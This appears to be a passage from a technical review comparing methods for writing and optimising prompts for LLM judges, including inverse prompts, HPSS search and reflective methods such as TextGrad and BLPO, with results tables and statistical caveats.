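| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.386 | 0.399 | 3% | 46% |
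| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.436 | 0.484 | 11% | 38% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.391 | 0.423 | 8% | 33% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.512 | 0.540 | 5% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, white-box | 0.374 | 0.404 | 8% | 33% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, white-box | 0.420 | 0.484 | 15% | 54% |

For the white-box Qwen model, the paper reports a 60% gain over the forward prompt, but the correct figure is 54%. The gains in that row of the published results were calculated by dividing by LLaMA's forward scores instead of Qwen's. The same error inflates the gain on the XSUM summaries from 84% to 247%, which seems to be why the paper says gains on XSUM reach 250%.

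The largest gain among the four official models was from a Spearman correlation of 0.436 to 0.484. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, this means that the judge and humans put about 67 of every 100 pairs of texts in the same order, up from about 65.

The next table shows, for each set of texts, the inverse prompt's Spearman correlation minus that of the best human-written prompt. A negative number means the human-written prompt did better.

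| Judge model | SummEval | QAGS (CNN/Daily Mail) | QAGS (XSUM) | Topical-Chat | WMT-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −0.046 | +0.075 | +0.001 | +0.002 | +0.034 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.044 | +0.007 | +0.041 | +0.104 | +0.042 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +0.025 | +0.040 | +0.029 | +0.052 | +0.018 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | +0.006 | +0.034 | +0.053 | +0.038 | +0.007 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, white-box | +0.047 | +0.021 | +0.102 | −0.005 | −0.017 |
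| Qwen-2.5-7B, white-box | −0.004 | +0.104 | +0.174 | +0.037 | +0.009 |

For the official models, the inverse prompt came out ahead in 19 of 20 comparisons, though five of those leads were 0.007 or less. Pearson's correlation adds one more win for the human-written prompts. The full list of cases where they did better is:

- **Qwen-2.5-3B on SummEval**, by 0.385 to 0.339 on Spearman and by a much wider margin, 0.458 to 0.341, on Pearson.
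- **LLaMA-3.1-8B on WMT-22**, on Pearson only, by 0.292 to 0.256.
- **White-box LLaMA on Topical-Chat**, by 0.446 to 0.441 on Spearman and 0.436 to 0.422 on Pearson.
- **White-box LLaMA on WMT-22**, by 0.274 to 0.257 on Spearman and 0.274 to 0.256 on Pearson.
- **White-box Qwen on SummEval**, by 0.406 to 0.402 on Spearman and 0.467 to 0.425 on Pearson.

The Topical-Chat results deserve some caution because the human-written prompt printed for that dataset was the hasty adaptation described earlier. Topical-Chat also produced the largest single gain for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose average gain falls from 0.048 to 0.034 without it. The averages for the other three official models change less, and all four models keep an advantage, so the result doesn't depend on one bad human prompt.

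Inverse prompts also beat the prompts that HPSS, Wen and colleagues' search method, found for Qwen-2.5-7B, even when HPSS could use 100 rated examples. But BARTScore, an older automatic measure, sometimes does better than a judge with a good prompt. It uses no judging prompt and scores a text by the probability a small language model assigns to it. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, BARTScore reached a Spearman correlation of 0.680, compared with 0.661 for the inverse prompts for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.598 for those for LLaMA-3.1-8B. On the XSUM summaries, it did much worse than both.

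### Removing the human score

If an inverse prompt works because it would lead the judge to the human score, then removing the score from the example should make the prompt much less effective. Hong and colleagues tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B. They generated new prompts with the score rounded to one decimal place, with the range of possible scores removed, and with both the range and the score removed.

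| Numbers in the rated example | SummEval | QAGS (CNN/Daily Mail) | QAGS (XSUM) | Topical-Chat | WMT-22 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score and range | 0.418 | 0.661 | 0.524 | 0.502 | 0.313 | 0.484 |
| Rounded score and range | 0.423 | 0.635 | 0.495 | 0.532 | 0.301 | 0.477 |
| Score but no range | 0.427 | 0.652 | 0.422 | 0.516 | 0.301 | 0.464 |
| Neither | 0.405 | 0.662 | 0.437 | 0.533 | 0.306 | 0.469 |
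| *Best human-written prompt* | 0.374 | 0.654 | 0.483 | 0.398 | 0.271 | 0.436 |

With no numbers at all, the average fell only from 0.484 to 0.469, still above the human-written prompt's average. Pearson's correlation fell somewhat more, from 0.495 to 0.461. When the range was missing, the inverse model could often infer it from the score. For example, a translation score of 68 frequently led to a prompt with a scale from 0 to 100. When the score was missing too, the model tended to pick a common scale such as 1–10 or 0–100.

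The score people gave the example turns out to have little influence on the prompt's quality, so an unrated example may be nearly enough for anyone who has no human ratings. This also casts doubt on the most natural explanation of why the method works, which is that it produces a prompt that leads the judge to roughly the score people gave. That is the stated aim, but the procedure never runs the new prompt on the example to check.

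A single score couldn't identify a good prompt. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) defines inversion as finding any prompt x whose response is close enough to the observed response y. For a long and unusual response, fairly few prompts may qualify. For a response that is just 0.667, a huge variety of prompts qualify, and many of them would score other summaries inaccurately, so the inverse model must be choosing among them on some other basis. Most of the benefit probably comes from the example, which shows what the texts look like and names the quality to assess, and from the training data, which shows how detailed instructions are usually written.

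On XSUM, however, both sets of prompts without a range did worse than the human-written prompt, by 0.061 and 0.046. It isn't clear whether the missing range caused this, because each row comes from newly generated prompts, and two generations from the same input might differ by as much.

### Larger models

Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen models of three sizes. The average for inverse prompts rose from 0.399 with the 3B model to 0.484 with the 7B and 0.540 with the 14B, a 35% increase overall. They present this as evidence that model scaling is effective.

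However, results with human-written prompts improved almost as much, from 0.386 to 0.512, or 33%. Most of the increase therefore comes from having a better judge. Inverse prompts beat human-written ones by 0.013, 0.048 and 0.028 at the three sizes, with no steady trend. Each judge was paired with an inverse model of its own size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a better prompt writer from that of a better judge.

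In the same figures, moving from the 7B to the 14B model with human-written prompts raised the average by 0.076, while keeping the 7B model and switching to inverse prompts raised it by 0.048. Someone who can run the larger model would gain more from that than from training an inverse model, although they could do both.

### How far to trust the comparison

The biggest weakness is that each inverse prompt depends on one randomly chosen example. A clear-cut example might lead to a better prompt than a borderline one, or a short article than a long one. The listed sampling temperature is 0.95, which makes the output random enough that the model would write a different prompt on a second attempt. The main tables give one figure for each combination of judge and texts, with no error bars and no measure of how the results vary across examples or repeated generations.

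The experiment without scores offers a rough substitute. It produced four versions of the inverse prompts for Qwen-2.5-7B, with averages between 0.464 and 0.484, all above the average of 0.436 for human-written prompts. This makes it less likely that the overall advantage was due to chance. The versions varied much more on individual sets of texts. On XSUM, their scores spread over about 0.10, which is larger than nearly all the differences between inverse and human-written prompts in these tests.

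The limited number of texts also adds uncertainty. The XSUM set has only 239 summaries, and the inverse prompt for Qwen-2.5-7B led by 0.041 there. If the scores from the two prompts correlate at 0.7, the usual formula for comparing two correlations measured on the same items gives a standard error of about 0.04, so the lead could easily be chance. Even if the scores correlate at 0.9, the standard error is about 0.025, and the evidence remains weak. The result is more convincing because nearly all the differences are in the same direction. But the 20 comparisons aren't independent, since they reuse the same texts and three of the four judges belong to one family.

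However, the gains of 3% to 11% may in one respect understate how much an inverse prompt would help someone who has no labelled data for choosing among human-written prompts. Each figure for human-written prompts is the best result from several prompts, and a person who picked one published prompt without testing it would, on average, have done worse.

However, nobody fitted the human prompts to these particular judges. A fairer test would give a person the same example and an hour with the same judge. Until someone runs that test, the comparison shows that inverse prompts can beat the templates people commonly copy, which is easier than beating what a careful person could write.

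The results also cover only small judges from 2024. The only closed model in the experiments, GPT-4o-mini, was given prompts made for Qwen, and Hong and colleagues compared those only with forward prompts. A much stronger judge might depend less on the prompt's wording, or it might make better use of a detailed prompt. The advantage first grew and then shrank across the three Qwen sizes, so those results don't show which is more likely.

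### Later work

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a test of inverse prompts on a 2026 judge. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) cite the method as a way to derive a prompt from a single example but don't test it. Their experiments with GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4 start from a prompt generated in the style of G-Eval and use five other methods to improve it.

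In more recent work on inversion, Suhail and colleagues train their inverse model from scratch. They have the target model generate text starting from each token in its vocabulary, reverse the order of the tokens, and train a new model to predict each previous token from those that come after it. A short second stage uses real prompts with the target model's responses. Like Hong and colleagues, they argue that the text should come from the target model, because an inverse model trained on other data would learn the patterns of that data instead. Their method needs only text from the target model and no base weights, so it could in principle suit a closed judge. But they tested it on recovering prompts, with Qwen3-0.6B and LLaMA-2 7B, and not on writing prompts for judges.

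Other researchers have automated writing criteria without inversion. *CDRRM* (2026) trains a small model to write rubrics by imitating those of a stronger teacher model. In *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025), the judge uses a general prompt to write a separate evaluation prompt for every test case, and the general prompt is gradually revised based on feedback from earlier cases. This requires no additional training. Comparing these approaches with inverse prompts, using the same judge and the same human ratings, would show whether training a model in reverse is worth the effort.

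## Searching for a better prompt with human-labelled examples

The forward and inverse methods each generate a single prompt without testing whether it works. Prompt search tests many candidate prompts on the same human-rated texts and compares the results.

The winning prompt's score in a search usually overstates its quality a little, because some of its lead over the other prompts is luck. Researchers therefore test it on rated texts held back from the search, so they need labels for testing as well as for choosing a prompt.

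Search methods differ mainly in where the candidate prompts come from. Some pick from a fixed list of options, and others ask a model to reword the best prompts so far or to revise a prompt to correct the judge's mistakes.

### How HPSS searches

HPSS, short for Heuristic Prompting Strategy Search, picks from a list. Wen and colleagues reduced a judging prompt to eight factors.

| Factor | Options | Number |
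|---|---|---|
| Scoring scale | 1–3, 1–5, 1–10, 1–50, 1–100 | 5 |
| Human-scored examples | 0, 3, 5, 10 | 4 |
| Criteria | none, human-written, generated by the judge | 3 |
| Reference answer by the judge | none, written beforehand, written along with the score | 3 |
| Explanation | none, before the score, after the score | 3 |
| Evaluation steps by the judge | no, yes | 2 |
| Questions by the judge about the particular text | no, yes | 2 |
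| Order of task description, rules and input | any order | 6 |

Scoring 800 summaries with all 12,960 combinations would take more than ten million calls to the judge. HPSS estimates which options are worth trying and tests only 71 combinations. It runs a separate search for each quality, such as coherence or fluency.

HPSS starts with MT-Bench's prompt for scoring a single answer and creates 20 variants by changing one factor at a time. It measures how well the scores from each of the 21 prompts correlate with the human ratings. It then calculates each option's advantage by subtracting the average correlation for all options of that factor from the option's own correlation. If a prompt has a correlation of 0.50 with no criteria, 0.52 with the judge's own criteria and 0.54 with human-written ones, the advantages are −0.02, 0 and 0.02.

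HPSS then keeps the five best prompts and makes two new ones from each, round after round, until it has used the remaining 50 evaluations. About four times in five it explores, meaning that it changes one factor of an existing prompt. It favours changes with a high value of

B = A_new − A_old + λ √(ln t / M)

where A_new and A_old are the advantages of the new option and the one it replaces, t is the search step, M is how often the new option has appeared so far, and λ is a fixed weight. The probability of choosing a change is proportional to exp(B/τ). A smaller τ makes the search stick more closely to the highest values of B.

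The last term in B is a bonus for rarely tried options, whose early estimates may be wrong. Wen and colleagues set λ to 4 and τ to 5, apparently with correlations multiplied by 100. If so, the bonus at step 50, on the original correlation scale, is about 0.056 for an option that has appeared twice and 0.018 for one that has appeared 20 times. A change whose B is 0.05 higher than another's is then about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

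The rest of the time HPSS exploits its estimates. It adds up the eight advantages in each untested combination and tries the one with the highest total, which can change several factors at once. (The paper's main text swaps the two probabilities, but its algorithm and list of settings agree on 0.2 for exploitation.)

After each exploration step, HPSS updates the advantage of the option it has just tried:

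A ← (A × N + [r_new − (r_parent − A_old)]) / (N + 1)

Here N is the number of earlier trials of that option, and r_new and r_parent are the correlations of the new prompt and the one it came from. Suppose the option has an advantage of 0.01 from 2 trials. The new prompt scores 0.56, its parent scored 0.52, and the replaced option has an advantage of 0.02. With an average option in that place, the parent would have scored about 0.50, so the new option is worth 0.06 more than average in this trial:

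A = (0.02 + 0.06) / 3 ≈ 0.027

HPSS then shifts all the advantages within the factor so that they average zero. If the factor has three options and the other two have advantages of 0.02 and −0.03, the new values are about 0.021, 0.014 and −0.036.

Adding advantages is accurate only if an option helps by the same amount whatever else the prompt contains. This is probably not quite true, since a list of steps may matter less in a prompt that already has detailed criteria. But HPSS uses the estimates only to choose which prompts to try, and it keeps the one with the best measured correlation.

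### Results against human-written prompts

Wen and colleagues tested HPSS on five datasets, with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B as judges. The datasets were SummEval, Topical-Chat, HANNA, and two sets of sentences about San Francisco hotels and restaurants, SFHOT and SFRES. The researchers used half of each dataset to guide the search and the other half for testing. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

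| Prompt | SummEval | Topical-Chat | SFHOT | SFRES | HANNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.432 | 0.562 | 0.346 | 0.335 | 0.464 |
| CloserLook with examples | 0.517 | 0.600 | 0.386 | 0.337 | 0.508 |
| Best human design, 20 samples per text | 0.532 | 0.660 | 0.402 | 0.367 | 0.555 |
| APE | 0.498 | 0.619 | 0.358 | 0.323 | 0.462 |
| OPRO | 0.512 | 0.695 | 0.374 | 0.353 | 0.506 |
| Greedy search | 0.531 | 0.668 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.518 |
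| HPSS | 0.564 | 0.740 | 0.431 | 0.405 | 0.545 |

CloserLook is a human-written design from 2023 that has the judge analyse a text before rating it. With human-scored examples added, it was the best human-written design in which the judge scores each text once. The designs in the third row average 20 of the judge's scores for each text.

HPSS beat the MT-Bench prompt by an average of 29.4% across both judges and all the datasets. The gains ranged from 14% for Qwen on SFHOT to 65% for Qwen on SFRES, where the MT-Bench prompt scored only 0.241. MT-Bench was the weakest of the human designs on every dataset, so CloserLook is a stronger baseline. On SummEval, HPSS scored 0.564 and CloserLook scored 0.517, a difference of about 9%.

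HANNA is an exception. On this dataset, a human design scored 0.555 with 20 samples per text, and HPSS scored 0.545 with one. When Wen and colleagues ran HPSS with 20 samples too, it scored 0.578.

Other search methods did less well. APE searches over wording by asking a model, here the judge itself, for new versions of the best prompts so far. On HANNA it scored 0.462, just below the MT-Bench prompt it started from, and on SFRES it also scored below its starting prompt. A search can end with a worse prompt than it started with because the prompt that scores best on one half of the data may do worse on the other half.

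OPRO shows a model the best candidates so far with their scores and asks it for another. In this experiment, OPRO chose among HPSS's options instead of writing new text. Greedy search makes five random single-factor changes in each round and keeps the best result. With GPT-4o-mini, both methods did better than APE on every dataset, probably because HPSS's options allow larger changes than rewording does, such as adding scored examples or using a different scale. But with Qwen, APE beat both on SFHOT and was level with greedy search on SFRES.

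With Qwen on SummEval, the MT-Bench prompt scored 0.454. A search that made random changes instead of using the advantage estimates reached 0.544, and the full method reached 0.560. On Topical-Chat, the scores were 0.511, 0.650 and 0.697. Most of the gain on these two datasets came from trying candidates on human-rated texts. On SFHOT, the gain was much smaller, and the estimates accounted for about two thirds of it.

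A person who tried 71 combinations on the same labels might do just as well as HPSS, but the experiments didn't include one.

Wen and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-14B with searched prompts beat Qwen2.5-72B with human-written ones. The lead was clear on SummEval (0.560 to 0.525) and Topical-Chat (0.697 to 0.634), but only 0.002 on HANNA. For SFHOT, they list 0.431 for the smaller model, which seems to be GPT-4o-mini's score copied into the wrong row. The main results give 0.366, barely above the larger model's 0.362.

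Searching also helped when the judge compared two answers. Across three sets of answer pairs, Qwen2.5-14B agreed with human preferences 72.5% of the time with the MT-Bench prompt, 76.7% with the best human-designed prompt and 80.5% with the prompt found by HPSS. On one of these sets, the best prompt differed from the starting prompt in only one factor, and three search methods reached the same accuracy.

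### How many labels a search needs

HPSS used half of each dataset for its search, which was 800 rated summaries from SummEval and 180 rated replies from Topical-Chat. Few people who need a judging prompt have that many rated examples, so Wen and colleagues repeated the search with a tenth of each dataset, or about 160 summaries and 36 replies. With the resulting prompts, Qwen2.5-14B did only slightly worse than before and still did better than with the human-designed prompts.

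Hong and colleagues got less encouraging results from HPSS when they ran it with Qwen-2.5-7B to compare it with their inverse prompts. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| Labels | SummEval | QAGS (CNN/Daily Mail) | QAGS (XSUM) | Topical-Chat | WMT-22 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.373 | 0.514 | 0.164 | 0.465 | 0.161 | 0.335 |
| 30 | 0.403 | 0.530 | 0.354 | 0.478 | 0.198 | 0.392 |
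| 50 | 0.406 | 0.563 | 0.360 | 0.483 | 0.252 | 0.413 |
| 100 | 0.429 | 0.582 | 0.461 | 0.503 | 0.240 | 0.443 |
| *Best human-written prompt* | 0.374 | 0.654 | 0.483 | 0.398 | 0.271 | 0.436 |

On average, HPSS needed 100 labels to beat the best human-written prompt, and it did so by only 0.007. With 10 labels, it did far worse than a published prompt that needs no labels.

The two sets of results conflict less on individual datasets than on average. Wen and colleagues tried small label sets only on SummEval and Topical-Chat, and on both datasets HPSS also beat the human-written prompt in Hong and colleagues' test when it had at least 30 labels. With 100 labels it slightly beat the inverse prompt on both, by 0.011 and 0.001, although Hong and colleagues write that the inverse prompt won on every task. HPSS's losses to human-written prompts came from the QAGS and translation data, which Wen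 and colleagues didn't use.

The number of labels still matters a lot. A correlation of about 0.45 has a standard error of roughly 0.27 with 10 texts, 0.08 with 100 and 0.03 with 800. If 71 prompts were all equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would land about 0.19 above the average by chance with 100 labels, and 0.07 above it with 800. The real effect is smaller because the prompts are all tested on the same texts, so their errors partly cancel. But with 10 labels, the search is unlikely to distinguish a good prompt from one that scored well by chance.

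HPSS also draws on the human-labelled texts for the scored examples it can put in a prompt. When the search evaluates a text that is also one of the examples, it removes that example so that the judge can't copy the answer. With only 10 labels, the ten-example option uses all of them, so each prompt tested with that option contains only nine.

The choice of judge model may also explain some of the difference. Qwen-2.5-7B is half the size of the smallest judge that Wen and colleagues used, and a weaker model may benefit less from examples or detailed instructions. This remains a guess, because neither group ran the same datasets on both models.

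The baselines also differ. Hong and colleagues compared HPSS with the best of several human-written prompts for each task, which is harder to beat than any single prompt. But some of HPSS's lead on Topical-Chat may come from the poor human-written prompt.

Someone with few labels for a new task may be able to reuse settings found by a search on another task. Wen and colleagues applied the settings they had found for a quality on one dataset to the same quality on another, with Qwen2.5-14B as the judge. The settings for coherence on SummEval, for example, scored 0.516 on HANNA, compared with 0.459 for the MT-Bench prompt. In seven of eight such tests, the reused settings beat both the MT-Bench prompt and CloserLook with examples.

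### Learning from the judge's mistakes

A search can use correlation with the human ratings to pick the better of two prompts, but not to find out what is wrong with the worse one. Reflective methods use more of the information in the labels by showing a model the texts on which the judge and the human raters disagreed and asking it to revise the prompt.

Suppose a summary gets the story right but the date wrong, and a judge gives it 5 out of 5 for consistency while human raters give it 2. The judge's explanation mentions the people and events but not the date. A model that reads the explanation alongside the human score might add an instruction to check dates and numbers. The search then tests the revised prompt on other human-rated texts.

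*GEPA* (2025) is one of the best-known methods of this kind. According to Kleinkop and colleagues, it keeps a collection of prompts and has a model propose revisions after reading records of what the judge did. It tests each revision on a small batch of texts, then tests the promising ones more fully.

If one prompt works well on long summaries and another on short ones, GEPA can keep both, even if the second has a lower average, because a later revision may build on either. Another method, SIMBA, adds a rule or changes the examples at each step. In Kleinkop and colleagues' tests, the method that gave the best value depended on the judge.

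A model that sees only a judge's mistakes can easily overcorrect when it revises the prompt. *AutoRefine* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 to propose edits to prompts for judges of computer code. Each new reason to fail code must come with a reason to pass it, because the judge could otherwise drift towards rejecting everything. The method also limits the prompt's length and uses separate labelled examples to choose the final version.

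Iterating may also make the outcome depend less on the judge. *SPLICE* (2026) used six judge models in searching for rubrics that would match human ratings. The standard deviation of the correlations across judges was 0.166 when the search kept the best of several candidates (best-of-N) and 0.063 when it revised rubrics step by step.

### When revision helps, and when it stalls

Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, tested TextGrad on SummEval. In TextGrad, one model criticises the judge's scores, another turns the criticisms into suggested edits, and a third rewrites the prompt. The starting instruction for each quality was just "Rate from 1 to 5". The search used 160 rated summaries, and another 480 were used for testing.

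With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the search barely helped. Optimising a separate prompt for each quality worked best, raising the average Spearman correlation from 0.274 to 0.305. In six of the ten configurations, no revision beat the starting prompt. The reported gains are slightly overstated because they use the best of 12 steps.

Trying to improve all four qualities together caused much of the trouble. When one call had to suggest edits for all four, the suggestions became vague. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average rating of how closely they focused on a single quality fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. Accepting every revision without checking it could also lower the correlation considerably, from 0.283 to 0.184 within seven steps in one configuration.

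Good instructions also interfered with one another. Darshan and Divekar combined the instructions that had worked best separately for each of the four qualities into one prompt. The average correlation was 0.220, below the starting prompt's 0.284. The instruction for fluency had grown to about 800 tokens, while the one for relevance was still about four tokens long. Darshan and Divekar suspect that the long instruction drew the judge's attention away from the short one.

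Prompt search helped much more with stronger models. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the judge and DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing the revisions, separate prompts for each quality improved from 0.287 to 0.403. Prompts for all four qualities together gained less, but they started and ended higher, at up to 0.429. So the earlier stagnation doesn't mean that prompt search fails in general. Since both models changed, it's unclear whether the larger gains came from the better judge or the better prompt writer.

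A search can also make a judge more accurate but less consistent. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, GPT-4.1 chose the better of two answers to questions about images. Searching for a prompt with TextGrad raised its accuracy from 62.9% to 73.0% on one benchmark and from 80.8% to 82.1% on another. But its consistency, the share of pairs on which it made the same choice when the answers were swapped, fell from 80.1% to 74.9% on the first benchmark and from 86.3% to 83.6% on the second. On the second benchmark, it also got slightly fewer pairs right in both orders than before the search.

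A selective version of the paper's own label-free method revises the general prompt only when swapping the answers changes the judge's choice. It got 64.8% and 80.8% of pairs right in both orders, compared with 61.5% and 74.1% for TextGrad. Without labels, though, the method cannot detect when the judge picks the wrong answer in both orders.

Sometimes a search meets its target in an unwanted way. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) optimised a prompt that generates rubrics, to make a judge prefer writing by human experts to writing by a model. Muse Spark 1.1 generated the rubrics, wrote the model's texts and acted as the judge, while Kimi-K2.6 revised the prompt. The average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human writing and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's. But the new rubrics also rewarded sections that read like miniature papers, which nobody had intended. The search optimised for a preference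 for human texts, which is only a rough stand-in for good judgement about writing.

### Judges that look at images

Reflective search is harder when the judge assesses images. The model that revises the prompt needs examples of the judge's mistakes, but each image takes up many tokens, and performance tends to drop sharply beyond five to ten images. With only a few mistakes to work from, the model may write a prompt that fits those but few others.

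Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the images with written descriptions at this stage. An ordinary caption might describe a woman at a table but omit her six fingers, the detail that lowered the human score. Their method, BLPO, therefore searches jointly for a judging prompt p and a description prompt q that tells a model which details to describe.

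In each round, BLPO tries several versions of q. It uses the resulting descriptions to write a revised judging prompt p′, then measures how much the revision helps:

score(q; p) = (1/n) Σ [ℓ(f(xᵢ; p), yᵢ) − ℓ(f(xᵢ; p′), yᵢ)]

Here f(xᵢ; p) is the judge's score for image xᵢ, yᵢ is the human label, n is the number of images in the batch, and ℓ measures the error. If ℓ counts wrong answers, and the old prompt gets 6 of 10 images wrong and the new one gets 2, the description prompt scores 0.4. BLPO keeps the revision from the best description prompt and starts the next round. The judge itself always sees the original images.

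Pan and colleagues tested three judges on four datasets covering unsafe images, naturalness, and two kinds of match between image and text. OpenAI's o3 revised the prompts. The table shows macro F1 averaged over the datasets. In these tests, APO, another reflective method, worked from the original images.

| Judge model | Starting prompt | APO | TextGrad | OPRO | BLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
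| Llama 4 Scout | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

All four methods improved the averages, and BLPO improved them most. Much of its lead with Maverick comes from the unsafe images, where it scored 0.89 and the next best method scored 0.72. On several other combinations of judge and dataset, BLPO only tied with TextGrad. The written descriptions were useful only when the prompt that produced them was also found by search. With Scout, replacing that prompt with a fixed request to describe the image in detail lowered the average from 0.54 to 0.47.

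These gains are over very bare prompts, such as "Is this ad image safe or unsafe?" For naturalness, the starting prompt asked for a score from 1 to 7 and defined only the two ends. The optimised prompt defines every level, caps the score at 3 if flaws affect the main subject, and tells the judge to choose the lower of two scores when unsure. A careful person could write most of that, but would need labelled examples to know whether the judge should choose the higher or lower score when unsure. Darshan and Divekar's starting prompt was just as bare, so neither experiment shows that reflective search beats a good human-written prompt.

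*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) compares GEPA's prompts with hand-written instructions for judging AI agents, which is closer to the missing comparison. But a second LLM graded the output of the GEPA-optimised judges, so the grades measure agreement with another model, and a human check would still be necessary.

### Optimising the model being judged

Many papers combine LLM judges with prompt optimisation but optimise a prompt other than the judge's. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) optimises the prompt of the model that answers legal questions. The judge scores the answers, and the search keeps the prompt whose answers score highest.

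The answers' scores improved across all areas of law, jurisdictions and languages tested. Prompts optimised for a lenient judge also worked better with a strict judge than prompts optimised for a strict judge did with a lenient one. But these scores measure how well the answers suit the judge, not how closely the judge agrees with people, and the answers might even score higher because of the judge's faults. Results like these therefore can't count as evidence for better judging prompts.

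### Labels, computing and money

A search needs a modest amount of computing. When HPSS used half of a dataset as labelled examples, it cost about $8 per quality with GPT-4o-mini, or about $140 for all 18 qualities in the main experiments. With Qwen2.5-14B, each quality took about 40 minutes on four H100 GPUs. Using a tenth of the dataset instead cuts the cost to about a fifth. Reflective methods can use many tokens. One of Kleinkop and colleagues' best settings for Gemma 4 used 18.7 million.

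A search can reduce the total number of calls to the judge when the alternative is to score every text 20 times. For one quality on SummEval, HPSS makes about 57,000 calls during the search. After that it needs one call per text instead of 20, so it uses fewer calls overall after about 3,000 texts. This ignores differences in prompt length, which can be large if the winning prompt contains ten scored examples.

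Human ratings are likely to cost more than the computing. If three people each spend two minutes on a summary, rating 800 summaries takes 80 hours of work and rating 100 takes 10. The reflective studies mostly used between 100 and 200 labels for the search: 160 for Darshan and Divekar, 125 to 127 in *AutoRefine*, and 100 to 200 images per dataset for Pan and colleagues. The final test requires more labels.

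Results from smaller searches are hard to trust. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 rated answers as examples in a judge's prompt and kept 10 for testing. A measure of agreement with the human ratings rose from 0.80 to 0.86. With only 10 test answers, a few changed scores could account for the whole improvement.

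## Which features of a prompt matter: role, criteria, steps, tone and scale

A search can find a prompt that works well without showing which part of it makes the difference. Knowing which part does would help anyone who writes prompts by hand. It would also help explain why inverse prompts, which a specially trained model writes, tend to beat human-written ones.

### Three prompts for the same task

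Hong and colleagues print the prompts they used for judging whether a summary is consistent with its article.

| Feature | Human-written | Inverse, for Qwen-2.5-7B | Inverse, for LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | None | "an advanced AI assistant" | An expert in factual consistency |
| Consistent means | The article entails every statement | The article entails every sentence, with no contradictions | The article explicitly mentions every fact |
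| Steps | Three, loosely worded | Three, worded as commands | None |
| Tone | Polite | Formal | Conversational |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The human-written prompt still contains text meant for annotators. It includes the instruction to keep the document open and a remark that annotators "were also asked to penalise summaries that contained hallucinated facts". The judge has to infer that this remark also applies to its own task.

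Hong and colleagues suggest that Qwen's inverse prompt works partly because it defines consistency through entailment, meaning that the article must logically imply what the summary says. But the human-written prompt also requires "only statements that are entailed by the source document". One of the inverse prompt's steps even lists "omitted key details" among the inconsistencies to look for, and this kind of surplus requirement seems to have hurt the forward prompts.

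The role, wording, steps and scale all changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. It does support two weaker conclusions. LLaMA's inverse prompt has no steps and still beat the human-written prompt on both sets of QAGS summaries, so steps aren't essential for that judge. A scale from 0 to 1 isn't enough by itself to make a prompt work well, because the forward prompts used it too and did worst.

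The human-written prompt also includes an instruction to output the score directly, which Qwen's inverse prompt lacks, so a judge given the inverse prompt may have written out some reasoning first. Separating these effects requires experiments that change one feature at a time.

### Estimates for single features

HPSS, the search method of Wen and colleagues, produces estimates of this kind as a by-product. The table gives the advantage of selected options, defined as their correlation with human ratings relative to the average for the same feature. Each value is an average over 18 qualities, such as the coherence of summaries or the complexity of stories, followed by the standard deviation across those qualities after the ± sign.

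| Option | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale from 1 to 3 | −0.035 ± 0.018 | −0.035 ± 0.024 |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.003 ± 0.018 | +0.004 ± 0.018 |
| Scale from 1 to 10 | +0.015 ± 0.009 | +0.020 ± 0.017 |
| Scale from 1 to 100 | +0.022 ± 0.009 | +0.007 ± 0.020 |
| No criteria | −0.002 ± 0.018 | −0.005 ± 0.019 |
| Human-written criteria | +0.008 ± 0.023 | +0.003 ± 0.022 |
| Criteria written by the judge | −0.006 ± 0.019 | +0.002 ± 0.017 |
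| Steps written by the judge | −0.003 ± 0.006 | −0.003 ± 0.020 |
| Judge's own questions about the text | −0.022 ± 0.026 | −0.030 ± 0.019 |
| Explanation before the score | −0.006 ± 0.020 | 0.000 ± 0.017 |
| No scored examples | −0.022 ± 0.029 | +0.005 ± 0.034 |
| Three scored examples | +0.007 ± 0.020 | +0.009 ± 0.032 |
| Ten scored examples | +0.015 ± 0.030 | −0.014 ± 0.028 |
| No reference answer | +0.090 ± 0.058 | +0.055 ± 0.047 |
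| Reference answer written with the score | −0.130 ± 0.116 | −0.044 ± 0.099 |

Most of these effects are small and vary a lot from task to task. Across all the options and both judges, the standard deviation is larger than the average effect in 45 of 56 cases, so the average can be right overall but is a poor guide to any single task. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, human-written criteria have an average advantage of 0.008 and a standard deviation of 0.023. If the effects follow a normal distribution, these criteria would do worse than the average option on more than a third of qualities.

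The estimates are also rough. Each search tries only 71 prompts, and most of them use options that did well early on, so an option that did badly at first gets few further trials.

Both judges did badly when they used the 1–3 scale and when they wrote their own questions about each text before scoring. Reference answers had the largest effect. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own version of the text along with the score, the correlation was about 0.22 lower than when it didn't. The judge may be marking texts down for differing from its own version, even though two good summaries can differ a great deal.

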